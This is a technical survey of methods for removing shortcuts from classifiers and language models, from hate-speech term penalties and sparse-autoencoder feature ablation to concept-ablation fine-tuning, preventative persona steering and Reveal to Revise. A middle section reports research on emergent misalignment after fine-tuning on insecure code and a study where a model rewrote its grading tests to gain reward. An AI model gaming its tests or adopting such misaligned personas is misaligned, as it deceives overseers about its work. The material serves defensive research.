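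The test biographies had the same kind of gender imbalance as the training set, so using gender helped there. The small loss on biographies therefore doesn't necessarily mean that debugging harmed the classifier.

Names were easier to remove. For the posts about atheism and Christianity, workers' votes switched off 14.3 features on average. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on similar posts, but it rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same two subjects. The gain was much smaller for sentiment, where networks trained on clothing reviews had learned to treat phrases like "my 3 year old" as a sign of a happy customer. Switching off six features raised macro F1 on music reviews from 0.695 to 0.701.

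Reviewing a word cloud for each feature is practical with 30 features, but BERT's base version has 768 before its final layer. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also warn that a single feature can detect both useful and harmful patterns, so disabling it removes both.

### Penalising group terms

In hate speech detection, the words a classifier should not rely on are often known in advance. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, took 25 terms for social groups, including "muslim", "gay" and "women", from the words that a simple classifier weighted most heavily. A BERT model fine-tuned on posts from the social network Gab labelled a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa as hate speech because it contained the word "black".

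The researchers added a penalty on the importance of these terms:

L = L_task + α Σ φ(w)²

The sum covers the group terms in a text, and φ(w) is the change in the classifier's score from masking the word w. The score is positive for hate speech and negative otherwise. This method resembles RRR, but it uses the effect of masking a word where RRR uses an input gradient.

Suppose the classifier gives the sentence "The Muslim family next door runs a bakery" a score of 1.2. Masking "Muslim" lowers the score to −0.8, so the word's importance is 2. With α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 2² = 0.4. If training reduces the importance to 0.3 and leaves the masked score at −0.8, the full sentence's score becomes −0.5, which is correct, and the penalty falls to 0.009.

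In a hateful sentence, a word like "Muslim" may matter because of its neighbours. Suppose it adds 2 to the classifier's score by itself and another 3 beside a dehumanising word. Masking the word, called occlusion, gives it an importance of 5, so penalising this importance also discourages the classifier from using the useful combination. Sampling and occlusion (SOC) replaces the neighbouring words with alternatives from a language model and averages the effect of masking across them. If 5% of those alternatives contain a dehumanising word, the importance is 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 2.15, so the SOC penalty acts mainly on what the word contributes by itself.

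Kennedy and colleagues tested the classifiers on Gab posts and on 12,500 New York Times articles containing the terms. They assumed that none of the articles was hate speech, so accuracy on the articles measures only false alarms, and a classifier that never labelled anything as hate speech would score 100%. The last two columns show results from *Reproducibility Report* (2021), in which Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick tried to reproduce the original results, starting from the original code.

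| Training | Gab F1 | News accuracy | Gab F1, repeated | News accuracy, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 67.91% | 77.79% | 60.14% | 70.48% |
| Group terms deleted | 63.44% | 89.78% | 57.84% | 84.35% |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.14% | 89.43% | 56.45% | 90.23% |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.52% | 83.16% | 64.24% | 74.56% |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.67% | 90.06% | – | – |

Deleting the words made the classifier miss more hate speech. The stronger SOC penalty cut false alarms on news by more than half, with a much smaller loss on Gab. The occlusion penalty did worse on Gab than SOC. It found slightly more of the hate speech than the uncorrected classifier but raised more false alarms, which is not what we would expect from the masking example.

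The repeated runs had lower scores but showed the same direction of change on Gab. Purohit and colleagues report that they reproduced the claimed improvements on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, but in their runs the SOC penalty lowered news accuracy from 91.87% to 90.86%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The original gain had been only about three points. On a Twitter dataset they added, the penalty raised F1 from 51.58% to 66.38%.

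After the correction, words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" became more important in the Gab classifier. "Mosques" became less important although it wasn't on the list, which might mean that the penalty spread to related words. But unrelated words such as "nitrous" also fell in the ranking, so this is weak evidence that penalizing a short list of words also reduces the importance of their synonyms.

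### Rules about how words combine

In *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021) let people write corrections as rules, such as "this word matters when it describes that group", which a list of terms can't express. Their method, REMOTE, adapts a trained classifier to a new source of text when the original training data are no longer available.

Three graduate students looked at word scores for unlabelled texts from the new source. The classifier had labelled one of these texts, "They prove more distressing than attractive", as positive. The rule for it assigns the label "negative" to a negative word followed by "than" and then a positive word, and includes advice to raise the importance of the negative word. A parser turns the written rule into logic that software can apply to other texts.

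Exact matching would accept only sentences with the same words. Soft matching also accepts close synonyms, so the rule covers "Self-flagellation is more depressing than entertaining". It allows some error in distances too. If a rule says that two words are at most d₀ words apart and the actual distance d is larger, the match gets the score

z = max(1 − ¼((d − d₀)/(d₀ + 1))², 0)

For a limit of 3 and a distance of 5, z is 1 − ¼ × (2/4)² ≈ 0.94. If the synonym match scores 0.8, the combined score is 0.94 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.74. The software compares this with a threshold, which was between 0.55 and 0.7 in the tests.

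Each match supplies a label and a target for the word's importance. The target is 0 for rules that lower importance and 1 for rules that raise it. Training penalises the squared distance between the word's importance and its target. Rules can also set targets for interactions, which measure how much the importance of one phrase changes when the software masks another.

The 34 rules for Gab posts matched 329 texts under strict matching and 370 under soft matching. About three quarters of the strict matches had the right label. The table shows F1, then bias, on Gab for classifiers trained on two other collections. Bias is again the false-positive gap, here summed over many group terms on synthetic sentences, so its scale differs from FIND's.

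| Original data and model | Before | Penalties only | Penalties and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval, BERT-Large | 31.4 / 124.3 | 37.5 / 55.5 | 46.1 / 15.3 |
| Stormfront, BERT-Large | 41.9 / 17.1 | 45.7 / 0.5 | 52.2 / 10.0 |
| HatEval, RoBERTa | 30.9 / 61.6 | 40.5 / 15.9 | 44.7 / 97.8 |
| Stormfront, RoBERTa | 39.6 / 43.8 | 40.9 / 36.7 | 50.1 / 77.5 |

The penalties reduced bias in all four cases. Adding the labels always raised F1, but it left RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, more biased than before the correction. This is possibly because the Gab rules all gave the label "hateful", so any rule that matched harmless posts about a group would have trained the classifier to label those posts hateful.

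Yao and colleagues also compared REMOTE with ordinary labelling that took people the same amount of time. REMOTE had a higher F1 on Gab in every comparison, although its lead over the best alternative for HatEval and BERT-Large wasn't statistically significant.

### Judging features when every example fits the shortcut

FIND's annotators struggled with features that mixed gender and occupation. SHIFT, a method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), first splits a language model's activations into narrower features, and a person then judges them.

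They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them:

x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

Each vᵢ is a direction, fᵢ is how strongly it is active, b is a constant and ε is what the dictionary does not capture. Once the directions are found, a person works out what each one represents from the texts that activate it, whereas a CAV requires someone to name the concept in advance.

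The test classifier separated professors from nurses using the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Its training biographies included only male professors and female nurses. Reweighting couldn't help without any female professors or male nurses, so a person had to decide which cue was the shortcut.

The software estimates how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's output, so that a person doesn't have to review the whole dictionary. A simple estimate multiplies the feature's activation by the slope of the output and reverses the sign. If a feature for "she" has an activation of 2 and the "nurse" score rises by 1.5 per unit, setting the feature to zero should lower the score by about 3. The researchers used a more accurate version that averages the slope at several points. A person reviews the features with large effects, and the software sets the ones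 they judge irrelevant to zero. The classifier can then train again without them.

The table shows accuracy on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy treats the classifier's answer as a guess at the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Irrelevant features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
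| Irrelevant features off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT performed almost as well as training on balanced data, without using any balanced data. Retraining helped the worst group most, with a gain of 13 points. When the researchers switched off individual neurons instead of dictionary features, profession accuracy reached only 75.5%, which supports splitting the activations into dictionary features first.

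The reviewer can judge only what the dictionary represents. The leftover term ε accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and the reviewer would not see any gender information it contained. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) examined a profession classifier of this kind with a dictionary specialised for rare concepts and found additional features for gendered pronouns and names, so a general dictionary may give the reviewer an incomplete list of features.

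*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compared a new method, CircuitLasso, with SHIFT on the same task in three language models. In CircuitLasso, a person also identifies the gender features, but the method ranks them differently. Its profession accuracy was comparable to SHIFT's, and its gender accuracy stayed near 50%. These results support the general approach beyond one small model, but the shortcut was again a well-known one that the researchers were looking for.

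### Results on new kinds of text

A rationale is the set of words or passages that a person marks as the reason for a label. Training can reward a model for relying on those words, much as HINT rewards heatmaps on the right part of an image. *ER-Test* (2022) points out that researchers had mostly tested such training on text similar to the training data, where a shortcut still works. It proposes testing on three other kinds of data: datasets from new sources, existing examples with small changes in meaning, and artificial examples that each check one language skill.

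The web pages used for FIND and the news articles used by Kennedy and colleagues are tests of the first kind. Both showed gains, but the feedback marked words or features to avoid, so these results are better evidence for removing a known shortcut than for training on complete rationales.

Generative language models can also be trained on written explanations. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) fine-tuned the language model Mistral to rate how natural a text was, with and without explanations in the training data. It trained models on two of its datasets and tested each on six others. Explanations reduced the average error in eight of the 12 cases and increased it in four. The error rose both times with movie texts, in one case from 0.082 to 0.100.

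In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) revisited penalties on group terms with a wider range of explanation methods. They measured unfairness by how much a prediction changed when software swapped the group mentioned in the text. If a classifier gives a comment about Muslims an 80% chance of being toxic, and the same comment 70% with "Christian" and 60% with "Jewish", the unfairness is the difference between 80 and the average of the other two scores, 65, which is 15 points.

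The penalties consistently reduced differences between groups in how often the classifier missed toxic comments, usually with little loss of accuracy. Results on other measures varied with the type of bias. An earlier study found that such penalties could harm both accuracy and fairness. Wang and colleagues think their results were better because they chose the penalty's strength based on both accuracy and fairness, rather than accuracy alone.

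The penalty can also make the explanation used to check it less reliable. When models were trained with penalties on attention (the weights that a language model gives to other words as it reads), attention-based explanations became much worse at identifying biased predictions. Explanations based on masking words or on the size of the gradients remained useful. But explanations were a poor way to choose the fairest of several models. Swapping group terms in validation texts and measuring the change worked better and usually took less computation.

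### Language models as judges

Language models might inspect explanations so that people don't have to. Wang and colleagues asked two models to find biased predictions among 4,000 that Qwen3-4B had made about comments mentioning race. The models either judged whether a prediction relied on bias or picked the five words that best explained it, and the researchers then searched those words for racial terms. A useful judge should flag predictions with high unfairness.

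| Judge | Predictions flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct judgement | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct judgement | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient size on racial terms, top half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

Qwen3-4B's direct judgements were worse than random guesses, since the predictions it flagged as unfair were fairer than the rest. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B did better but still missed many unfair predictions. The comparison favours the gradient method, which was given the words to check, while the direct judgements also had to identify the problem. Stronger models may do better, since Qwen3-4B is small and GPT-OSS-120B dates from 2025.

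Wang and colleagues left out language models that write down their reasoning before answering. Attribution methods mostly credited these models' answers to the reasoning instead of the words in the input, so a low score for a group term would not show that the model had ignored the term.

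## Using concept directions while fine-tuning language models

SHIFT removes unwanted features from a classifier that has already learned them. Developers can also use concept directions during fine-tuning to keep a language model from learning something unwanted.

In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. The size of the effect also depends on the questions asked. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in 6%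 on a set of 48.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as shortcut learning. Every example combines the task, writing insecure code, with the manner of someone deliberately hiding flaws, so nothing in the data favors learning one without the other. Reweighting the examples can't help, just as it couldn't with SHIFT's biographies of male professors and female nurses.

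The unwanted part of what a model learns in fine-tuning seems to correspond to a direction in its activations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports sparse autoencoder features that made GPT-4o give misaligned answers when the researchers added them to its activations. Subtracting the same features from misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

### Projecting the concept out during training

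Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. It has four steps:

1. Find candidate directions in the model's activations, using either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation.
2. Have the candidates interpreted, and choose those that represent the unwanted concept.
3. Fine-tune the model while projecting the chosen directions out of its activations.
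4. Run the finished model without the projection.

The projection uses P-ClArC's formula, but with a target of zero instead of the average for clean examples:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

where h stands for the activations and v is a direction of length one.

During training, the projection sets the next layer's input along v to zero for every example. The earlier layers' output along v can't affect the next layer's output, so minimizing the loss doesn't push them to produce more of it. The next layer's weights can't learn to use v either, because their input never contains it. However, later layers can produce v again, so one projection may not be enough.

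Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report these results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model fine-tuned on insecure code. The first column excludes incoherent answers. The second shows how often the model wrote insecure code on new tasks. A high figure there means the model learned what the data were supposed to teach.

| Training | Misaligned answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
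| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

CAFT with PCA removed most of the misalignment but lowered the task score by about nine points. The CAFT figures appear to come from the original paper rather than a new run, so small differences between the rows mean little.

GRASP is Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' own method, and it needs no labelled concept. It first fine-tunes the model normally and finds the strongest single pattern in the change to each weight matrix, written uvᵀ. It then starts again from the original weights and subtracts that pattern from every gradient g:

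g ← g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ

The method keeps the model from learning to rely on the pattern, without deleting what the original model had stored there. It assumes that the shortcut is much the same in every example while the task varies, as when the security flaws range from weak encryption to passwords left in the code. If the task were simple and uniform, the strongest pattern might reflect the task instead of the shortcut.

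They also tested a cue that occurs in real text. They fine-tuned a small model on 3,407 Reddit documents about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning, then asked it about subjects such as immigration and gun control. The probability of a right-leaning answer rose from 0.336 to 0.473. A CAFT-style projection, using directions that GRASP had found, lowered it only to 0.459, while GRASP lowered it to 0.397. The researchers say that GRASP also improved the financial answers, raising their score from 0.77 to 0.99 out of 5. But the model had scored 1.69 before any fine-tuning, so by this measure fine-tuning made its financial answers worse, even with GRASP.

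Nadaf tested projection on a 14-billion-parameter model, using directions computed before fine-tuning from differences in the model's activations. The model read the same answer after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful, so the differences reflected only the description of the speaker. Projecting these directions out during fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out random directions left them at 27.5%.

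However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The task and the misalignment overlap here, and Nadaf measured both with the same alignment ratings, so the result doesn't show how much performance on a harmless task would drop.

Projecting the same directions out of the weight gradients had no effect on the share of misaligned answers (26.6% compared with 26.7%). GRASP also works on gradients, but it takes its pattern from the weight changes. A direction that describes a concept in the activations may therefore be the wrong one for restricting the weights.

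### Adding the direction during training

Preventative steering, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds the unwanted direction instead of removing it. The direction is a persona vector, which represents a trait such as malice, sycophancy or hallucination. To compute it, software collects a model's answers under a prompt that asks for the trait and under one that asks for the opposite, then subtracts the second group's mean activations from the first's. During fine-tuning, the activations at layer l become

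h̃ = h + αe

where e is the persona vector and α is its strength. After training, developers stop adding the vector.

An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose the model's value for "malicious" starts at 0, but the model fits the training data best when the value is 3. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until they produced 3. If the software adds 3 during training, the weights don't need to change to produce it, and the value returns to 0 once the software stops adding it. If the software added only 1, fine-tuning would change the weights to produce the other 2. If it added 5, the weights would end up producing −2, which is below the starting value.

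Subtracting the vector during training should therefore backfire, because the weights would have to produce 6 to make up for a subtraction of 3. Nadaf cites such a result by Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in which steering a model away from the persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, though they ran each condition only once.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, applied the method to the more ordinary problem of teaching a 7-billion-parameter model 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. New facts resemble invented ones to the model, so learning many of them could make it hallucinate more. The table compares steering during training with subtracting the vector afterwards, each at the strength that returned hallucination to its original level.

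| Model | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% |
| Vector subtracted after training | 37% |
| Preventative steering | 79% |

Preventative steering also largely preserved accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while subtracting the vector afterwards lowered it substantially. On harmless medical data, preventative steering reduced hallucination and sycophancy to about zero, below the levels before steering, which fits the case where the software adds 5. MMLU accuracy hardly changed on this data.

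*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) independently tested the method on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The last two columns show how often the model gave the kind of bad answer it was trained to give.

| Training data | Misaligned elsewhere, unsteered | Misaligned elsewhere, steered | Bad answers in the domain, unsteered | Bad answers in the domain, steered |
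|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

Steering prevented almost all the misalignment, but on three datasets it also kept the model from learning much of the narrow task. A simpler method was to mix 5% ordinary examples into the training data. These were chosen because misaligned models predicted them much less well than an aligned model did. This left the narrow task intact and reduced misalignment by 94% on average, compared with 97% for steering, but the model gave more incoherent answers.

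Steering did not reduce performance on two harmless tasks. Accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language in which the model had little proficiency, even rose from 41.6% to 48.8%.

### Effects on refusal

Steering a model during fine-tuning can change how often it refuses harmful requests, and MMLU accuracy may not reveal the change. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that taught them to hallucinate or flatter. Steering against hallucination greatly reduced the share of harmful requests that the models obeyed, for example from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. Part of this reduction may only have offset the weakened refusal caused by the hallucination data. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, compliance with harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one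 test and fell slightly on another. MMLU accuracy barely changed throughout.

Steering suppressed the traits themselves less well than in the earlier tests. Hallucination scores were still at least 70% at the highest steering strength. Tang and colleagues used training data that taught the trait directly, and they steered at one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered at all of them. Either difference could explain the weaker result. Each figure comes from a single run.

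### Reinforcement learning

Preventative steering failed when Kaczér and colleagues used it in reinforcement learning, where a model produces its own answers and learns from the reward for each. Training on school mathematics normally raised a small model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. With the "evil" vector added, accuracy stayed at 66% at low strength and fell to 38% at high strength. This may be because the vector spoils the answers the model is learning from.

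Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, use a direction to change the reward instead. They trained models to write programs but also let them rewrite the tests that graded the programs, an obvious shortcut. They computed a "shortcut" direction from 60 pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding, and scored each attempt along it. If z is how far an attempt's score lies above the group average, in standard deviations, the reward r becomes

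r′ = r(1 − ασ(z))

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. Attempts at or below the average keep their full reward. The researchers call this a discount, but they set α to 2, and σ(z) is above 0.5 whenever z is positive. Every above-average attempt with a positive reward therefore gets a negative one, including any honest solution that happens to score high.

Without a correction, Phi-4-mini rewrote the tests in 99.9% of cases. This fell to 72.3% when the researchers projected the direction out as the model generated answers, and to 24.9% with the changed reward. The model's rate of correct solutions rose from 1.2% to 12.0%, close to the 15.2% it reached when it had no access to the tests. Penalising attempts that another language model judged to be cheating, which doesn't use a concept direction, reduced rewriting to 31.6%.

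### Comparison with adding an artifact to every class

Preventative steering looks much like A-ClArC, which adds an artifact's signal to images of every class. The comparison below is an inference from how the methods work, not a finding of the papers.

| | A-ClArC | CAFT | Preventative steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal along the direction in training | Raised in examples of every class | Set to zero in every example | Raised by the same amount in every example |
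| What stays the same | The labels | The training text | The training text |
| Who judges the direction | A person who sorts pictures by whether they show the artifact | Whoever interprets the candidate directions | A person names the trait, and software computes the vector and checks the sample answers |

A-ClArC and preventative steering both add a signal, but for opposite reasons. A-ClArC puts the watermark on cows so that it no longer helps to predict the label, and the network learns to ignore it. Preventative steering supplies a signal that helps to predict the training text, so that the weights don't have to produce it. The model therefore isn't trained to ignore the trait, and a prompt that evokes it might still bring it out.

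All three methods work less well when the direction captures only part of the concept. In A-ClArC, any part of the watermark that the CAV misses still predicts "horse". In CAFT, the model can still learn the concept through the part that the projection doesn't remove. In preventative steering, fine-tuning still shifts the weights toward the part of the trait that the vector lacks.

### When the model finds another route

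Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw signs of this when they replaced GRASP's pattern with a direction computed from labelled answers. Misalignment was 0.6% after one epoch but 3.3% after two.

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) showed that 20 sparse autoencoder features control misalignment, then penalised the model if fine-tuning strengthened them. If a feature's activation is 1 in the original model and 3 in the new one, the penalty is (3 − 1)² = 4, but if it falls to 0.5, there is no penalty. For features that misalignment weakens, only decreases are penalised. Across six kinds of training data, this reduced misalignment by 93% in one epoch and lowered performance on the narrow task by about 4%. In their own comparison, it gave a better trade-off than preventative steering.

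With more epochs, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. Freezing all the layers after the penalised one didn't stop this, so the misalignment didn't depend on changes in those layers. Replacing the activations at the penalised layer with the original model's removed the misalignment. A new search at that layer found other features that could control misalignment. Penalising both sets kept misalignment lower, so the original 20 features had evidently covered only part of the concept.

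A repair can also look complete because the test questions are too unlike the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines common remedies, including further training on harmless data and inoculation prompts. These prompts ask for the bad behaviour during training, and so do in words what preventative steering does with a vector. The resulting models could behave well on ordinary questions but give misaligned answers when the questions contained cues from the training data. Tests of a model fine-tuned on insecure code should therefore include some questions that resemble the coding tasks.

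## Running the whole cycle with Reveal to Revise

Most of the corrections described so far address one known shortcut. A network can rely on several, and removing one may leave the others in place or make the network rely on them more. Reveal to Revise (R2R), which Pahde and colleagues proposed in 2023, therefore repeats the search for shortcuts after every correction.

### The procedure

R2R takes a trained network and its labelled training data, and returns a corrected network.

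1. Search for weaknesses, using SpRAy or the pictures that matter most to individual internal features. If there are none, stop.
2. Label the affected examples, fit a CAV from the labels, and use it to compute masks if the correction needs them.
3. Correct the network, using the masks for RRR or CDEP and the CAV for a ClArC method.
4. Measure accuracy on the original test set and on a poisoned one. Also measure artifact relevance, the share of the heatmap that falls on the artifact.
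5. Return to step 1 with the corrected network.

In the horse library, the first round might find the watermark. Once the network stops using it, the hurdles in show-jumping photographs could become the most useful remaining cue, and only a second search would find them. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports a similar case with bird photographs that had both a misleading background and a watermark. In one run, an automated search based on the network's mistakes found the watermark only after training had dealt with the background.

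Software runs most of the cycle, but a 2025 paper on medical data by Pahde and colleagues lists three decisions that need an expert. The expert has to judge whether an unusual cluster or feature is a shortcut or a rare but valid reason for a prediction, check whether the suspected pictures really contain the artifact, and choose which concepts the network should unlearn. Ideally, developers and medical experts make these decisions together.

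In practice, a person also decides when to stop. SpRAy can produce clusters from any dataset, so "no weaknesses" means someone looked at the clusters and objected to none. The 2025 version of the algorithm instead repeats until the network has "converged", but its pseudocode doesn't define convergence.

### Comparing corrections on skin images and hand X-rays

The 2023 tests used the ISIC 2019 skin images and 12,611 hand X-rays labelled with bone age. Pahde and colleagues tested real artifacts and also added an artificial one, inserting the words "Clever Hans" at random sizes, positions and angles into 10% of the melanoma images and half of the X-rays of the youngest children. They then fine-tuned only the last dense layers of each network for 10 epochs, with or without a correction.

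Reveal to Revise poisoned the test set by adding the text to every image. For real artifacts, it used the computed masks to cut plasters or "L" markers out of affected images and paste them onto others. The table shows artifact relevance and accuracy on the poisoned skin images for the inserted text. The dashes mark the network that CDEP's software couldn't handle.

| Correction | VGG-16, accuracy | VGG-16, relevance | ResNet-18, accuracy | ResNet-18, relevance | EfficientNet-B0, accuracy | EfficientNet-B0, relevance |
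|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 76.3% | 35.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% | 63.9% |
| RRR | 32.4% | 12.0% | 75.7% | 16.9% | 65.9% | 24.6% |
| CDEP | 18.9% | 78.4% | 59.4% | 22.2% | – | – |
| P-ClArC | 19.1% | 76.1% | 34.4% | 33.6% | 29.8% | 62.5% |
| A-ClArC | 21.0% | 75.5% | 45.3% | 38.4% | 79.4% | 65.6% |

RRR was the most consistent method, and A-ClArC gave the best single result. On the original test images, however, RRR lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 89.5% to 84.8%, and A-ClArC lowered EfficientNet-B0's from 90.8% to 87.3%.

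Only RRR helped VGG-16 noticeably, and even then the network misclassified two thirds of the poisoned images. The researchers attributed this to retraining only the last layers. But on the X-rays with inserted text, the same limited retraining raised VGG-16's accuracy on the poisoned set from 13.6% to 64.7% with A-ClArC and to 58.5% with RRR. Retraining the last layers can therefore be enough for some tasks.

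Gains were smaller for the real artifacts, partly because these had reduced accuracy less. Pasting in plasters lowered the uncorrected networks' accuracy by between 5 and 9 points. RRR recovered 2.9 points in VGG-16, while no method gained as much as one point in the other two networks. For the "L" marker, A-ClArC raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 66.6% to 74.4%, but no other gain exceeded 3.5 points.

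### Why accuracy and relevance can disagree

A-ClArC raised EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on the poisoned set by 49 points, but the text's share of the heatmap also rose slightly. Both can happen because accuracy depends on which class scores highest, while a heatmap divides one class's score across the image.

Suppose an image shows a harmless mole with the text beside it. The lesion adds 4 to the score for "mole" and 2 to the score for "melanoma". In the uncorrected network, the text adds 4 to "melanoma" only, so "melanoma" wins by 6 to 4, and the text accounts for 67% of the winning score. Suppose the text adds 8 to both scores after the correction. "Mole" now wins by 12 to 10, and would win by the same margin without the text. But the text still accounts for 67% of the winning score, or 8 of the 12 points.

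A-ClArC does not prevent this, because adding the same amount to every class leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The frozen layers probably also still detected the text.

VGG-16 showed the opposite mismatch between the measures. RRR cut the text's relevance from 76.3% to 12.0%, but accuracy reached only 32.4%. The remaining relevance may have been enough to change many predictions, or the network may have had no good features to use instead. RRR also penalises gradients in the same region where the heatmap measures relevance, so a drop in relevance partly confirms that training reduced those gradients.

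Accuracy on the poisoned set is therefore better evidence that a repair changed the network's decisions, provided that accuracy on ordinary images does not fall. If relevance on the artifact is still high after a successful test, more testing is warranted, because the network still processes the artifact and might respond to it differently in other images.

The choice of classes in the test set also matters. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) compares A-ClArC with a rival method on images of one class, with and without the artifact. The uncorrected network did better on the images with the artifact because the artifact helped to identify that class. A-ClArC reduced reliance on the artifact but lowered accuracy on both sets. A network that stops using a helpful cue can be expected to lose some accuracy on images with that cue, so the loss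 on the clean images is stronger evidence of damage.

### Three rounds on one network

To show the full cycle, Pahde and colleagues corrected VGG-16 for three real artifacts in the skin images, one after another. They used RRR in every round and kept the penalties from earlier rounds, so the loss in the third round was

L = L_task + L_marker + L_plaster + L_ruler

where each of the last three terms is an RRR penalty with its own masks and includes its weight. Without the earlier penalties, the network could learn the old shortcuts again. Skin-marker ink still predicts the label in the training images, and it may even become more useful once the network can no longer rely on plasters.

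| Corrected so far | Relevance: marker | Relevance: plaster | Relevance: ruler | F1, original test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.4% | 45.5% | 24.2% | 73.9% |
| Marker | 13.1% | 35.0% | 21.3% | 73.8% |
| Marker and plaster | 12.8% | 16.8% | 16.8% | 73.9% |
| All three | 14.6% | 15.7% | 8.5% | 74.0% |

Correcting for the marker also reduced relevance on the plaster by 10.5 points. The researchers suggest that the network's features for these artifacts overlap, so a penalty on one can weaken the others. The effect doesn't always help, since relevance on the marker rose from 12.8% to 14.6% in the last round even though its penalty was still in place.

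The heatmaps changed more than the predictions. Over the three rounds, F1 on the poisoned sets rose from 61.3% to 62.0% for the marker, from 59.7% to 63.4% for the plaster and from 60.5% to 64.0% for the ruler. All three were at least ten points below the F1 on the original test set. The gap could exist because the model still relies on the artifacts or because the pasted artifacts hide part of the lesion, and these figures can't distinguish between the two causes.

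In a further check with SpRAy, images with plasters formed a separate cluster after the first round, but the cluster dispersed once the network had been corrected for plasters. This suggests that the network had begun to treat those images more like the rest. All three artifacts were already well known in this collection, so the experiment is stronger evidence for repeated correction than for the discovery of new artifacts.

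### Results from the 2025 medical extension

Pahde and colleagues later applied R2R to larger networks and more kinds of medical data. They inserted a dark microscope circle into 20% of the melanoma images and a timestamp into 10% of the images of diseased digestive tracts, and they raised the brightness of 10% of the chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart. The table shows accuracy on test sets with the artifact added to images of all classes. RRR used exact masks, so it has no figures for brightness.

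| Network | Artifact | No correction | RRR | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Microscope circle | 25% | 73% | 64% | 58% |
| VGG16 | Timestamp | 67% | 96% | 95% | 88% |
| VGG16 | Brightness | 53% | – | 82% | 78% |
| ResNet50 | Microscope circle | 28% | 51% | 76% | 59% |
| ResNet50 | Timestamp | 62% | 82% | 96% | 92% |
| ResNet50 | Brightness | 44% | – | 79% | 76% |
| Vision transformer | Microscope circle | 27% | 59% | 31% | 30% |
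| Vision transformer | Timestamp | 42% | 54% | 42% | 43% |
| Vision transformer | Brightness | 25% | – | 31% | 32% |

In the two convolutional networks, RR-ClArC brought accuracy on images with the timestamp or brightness artifact to within three points of accuracy on clean images. P-ClArC did well on some poisoned sets but damaged performance elsewhere, lowering VGG16's accuracy on clean skin images from 85% to 42%. A reactive version changes the activations only when a condition is met, such as the CAV detecting the artifact. It kept accuracy on the clean skin images at 84% and did about as well as P-ClArC on the poisoned ones.

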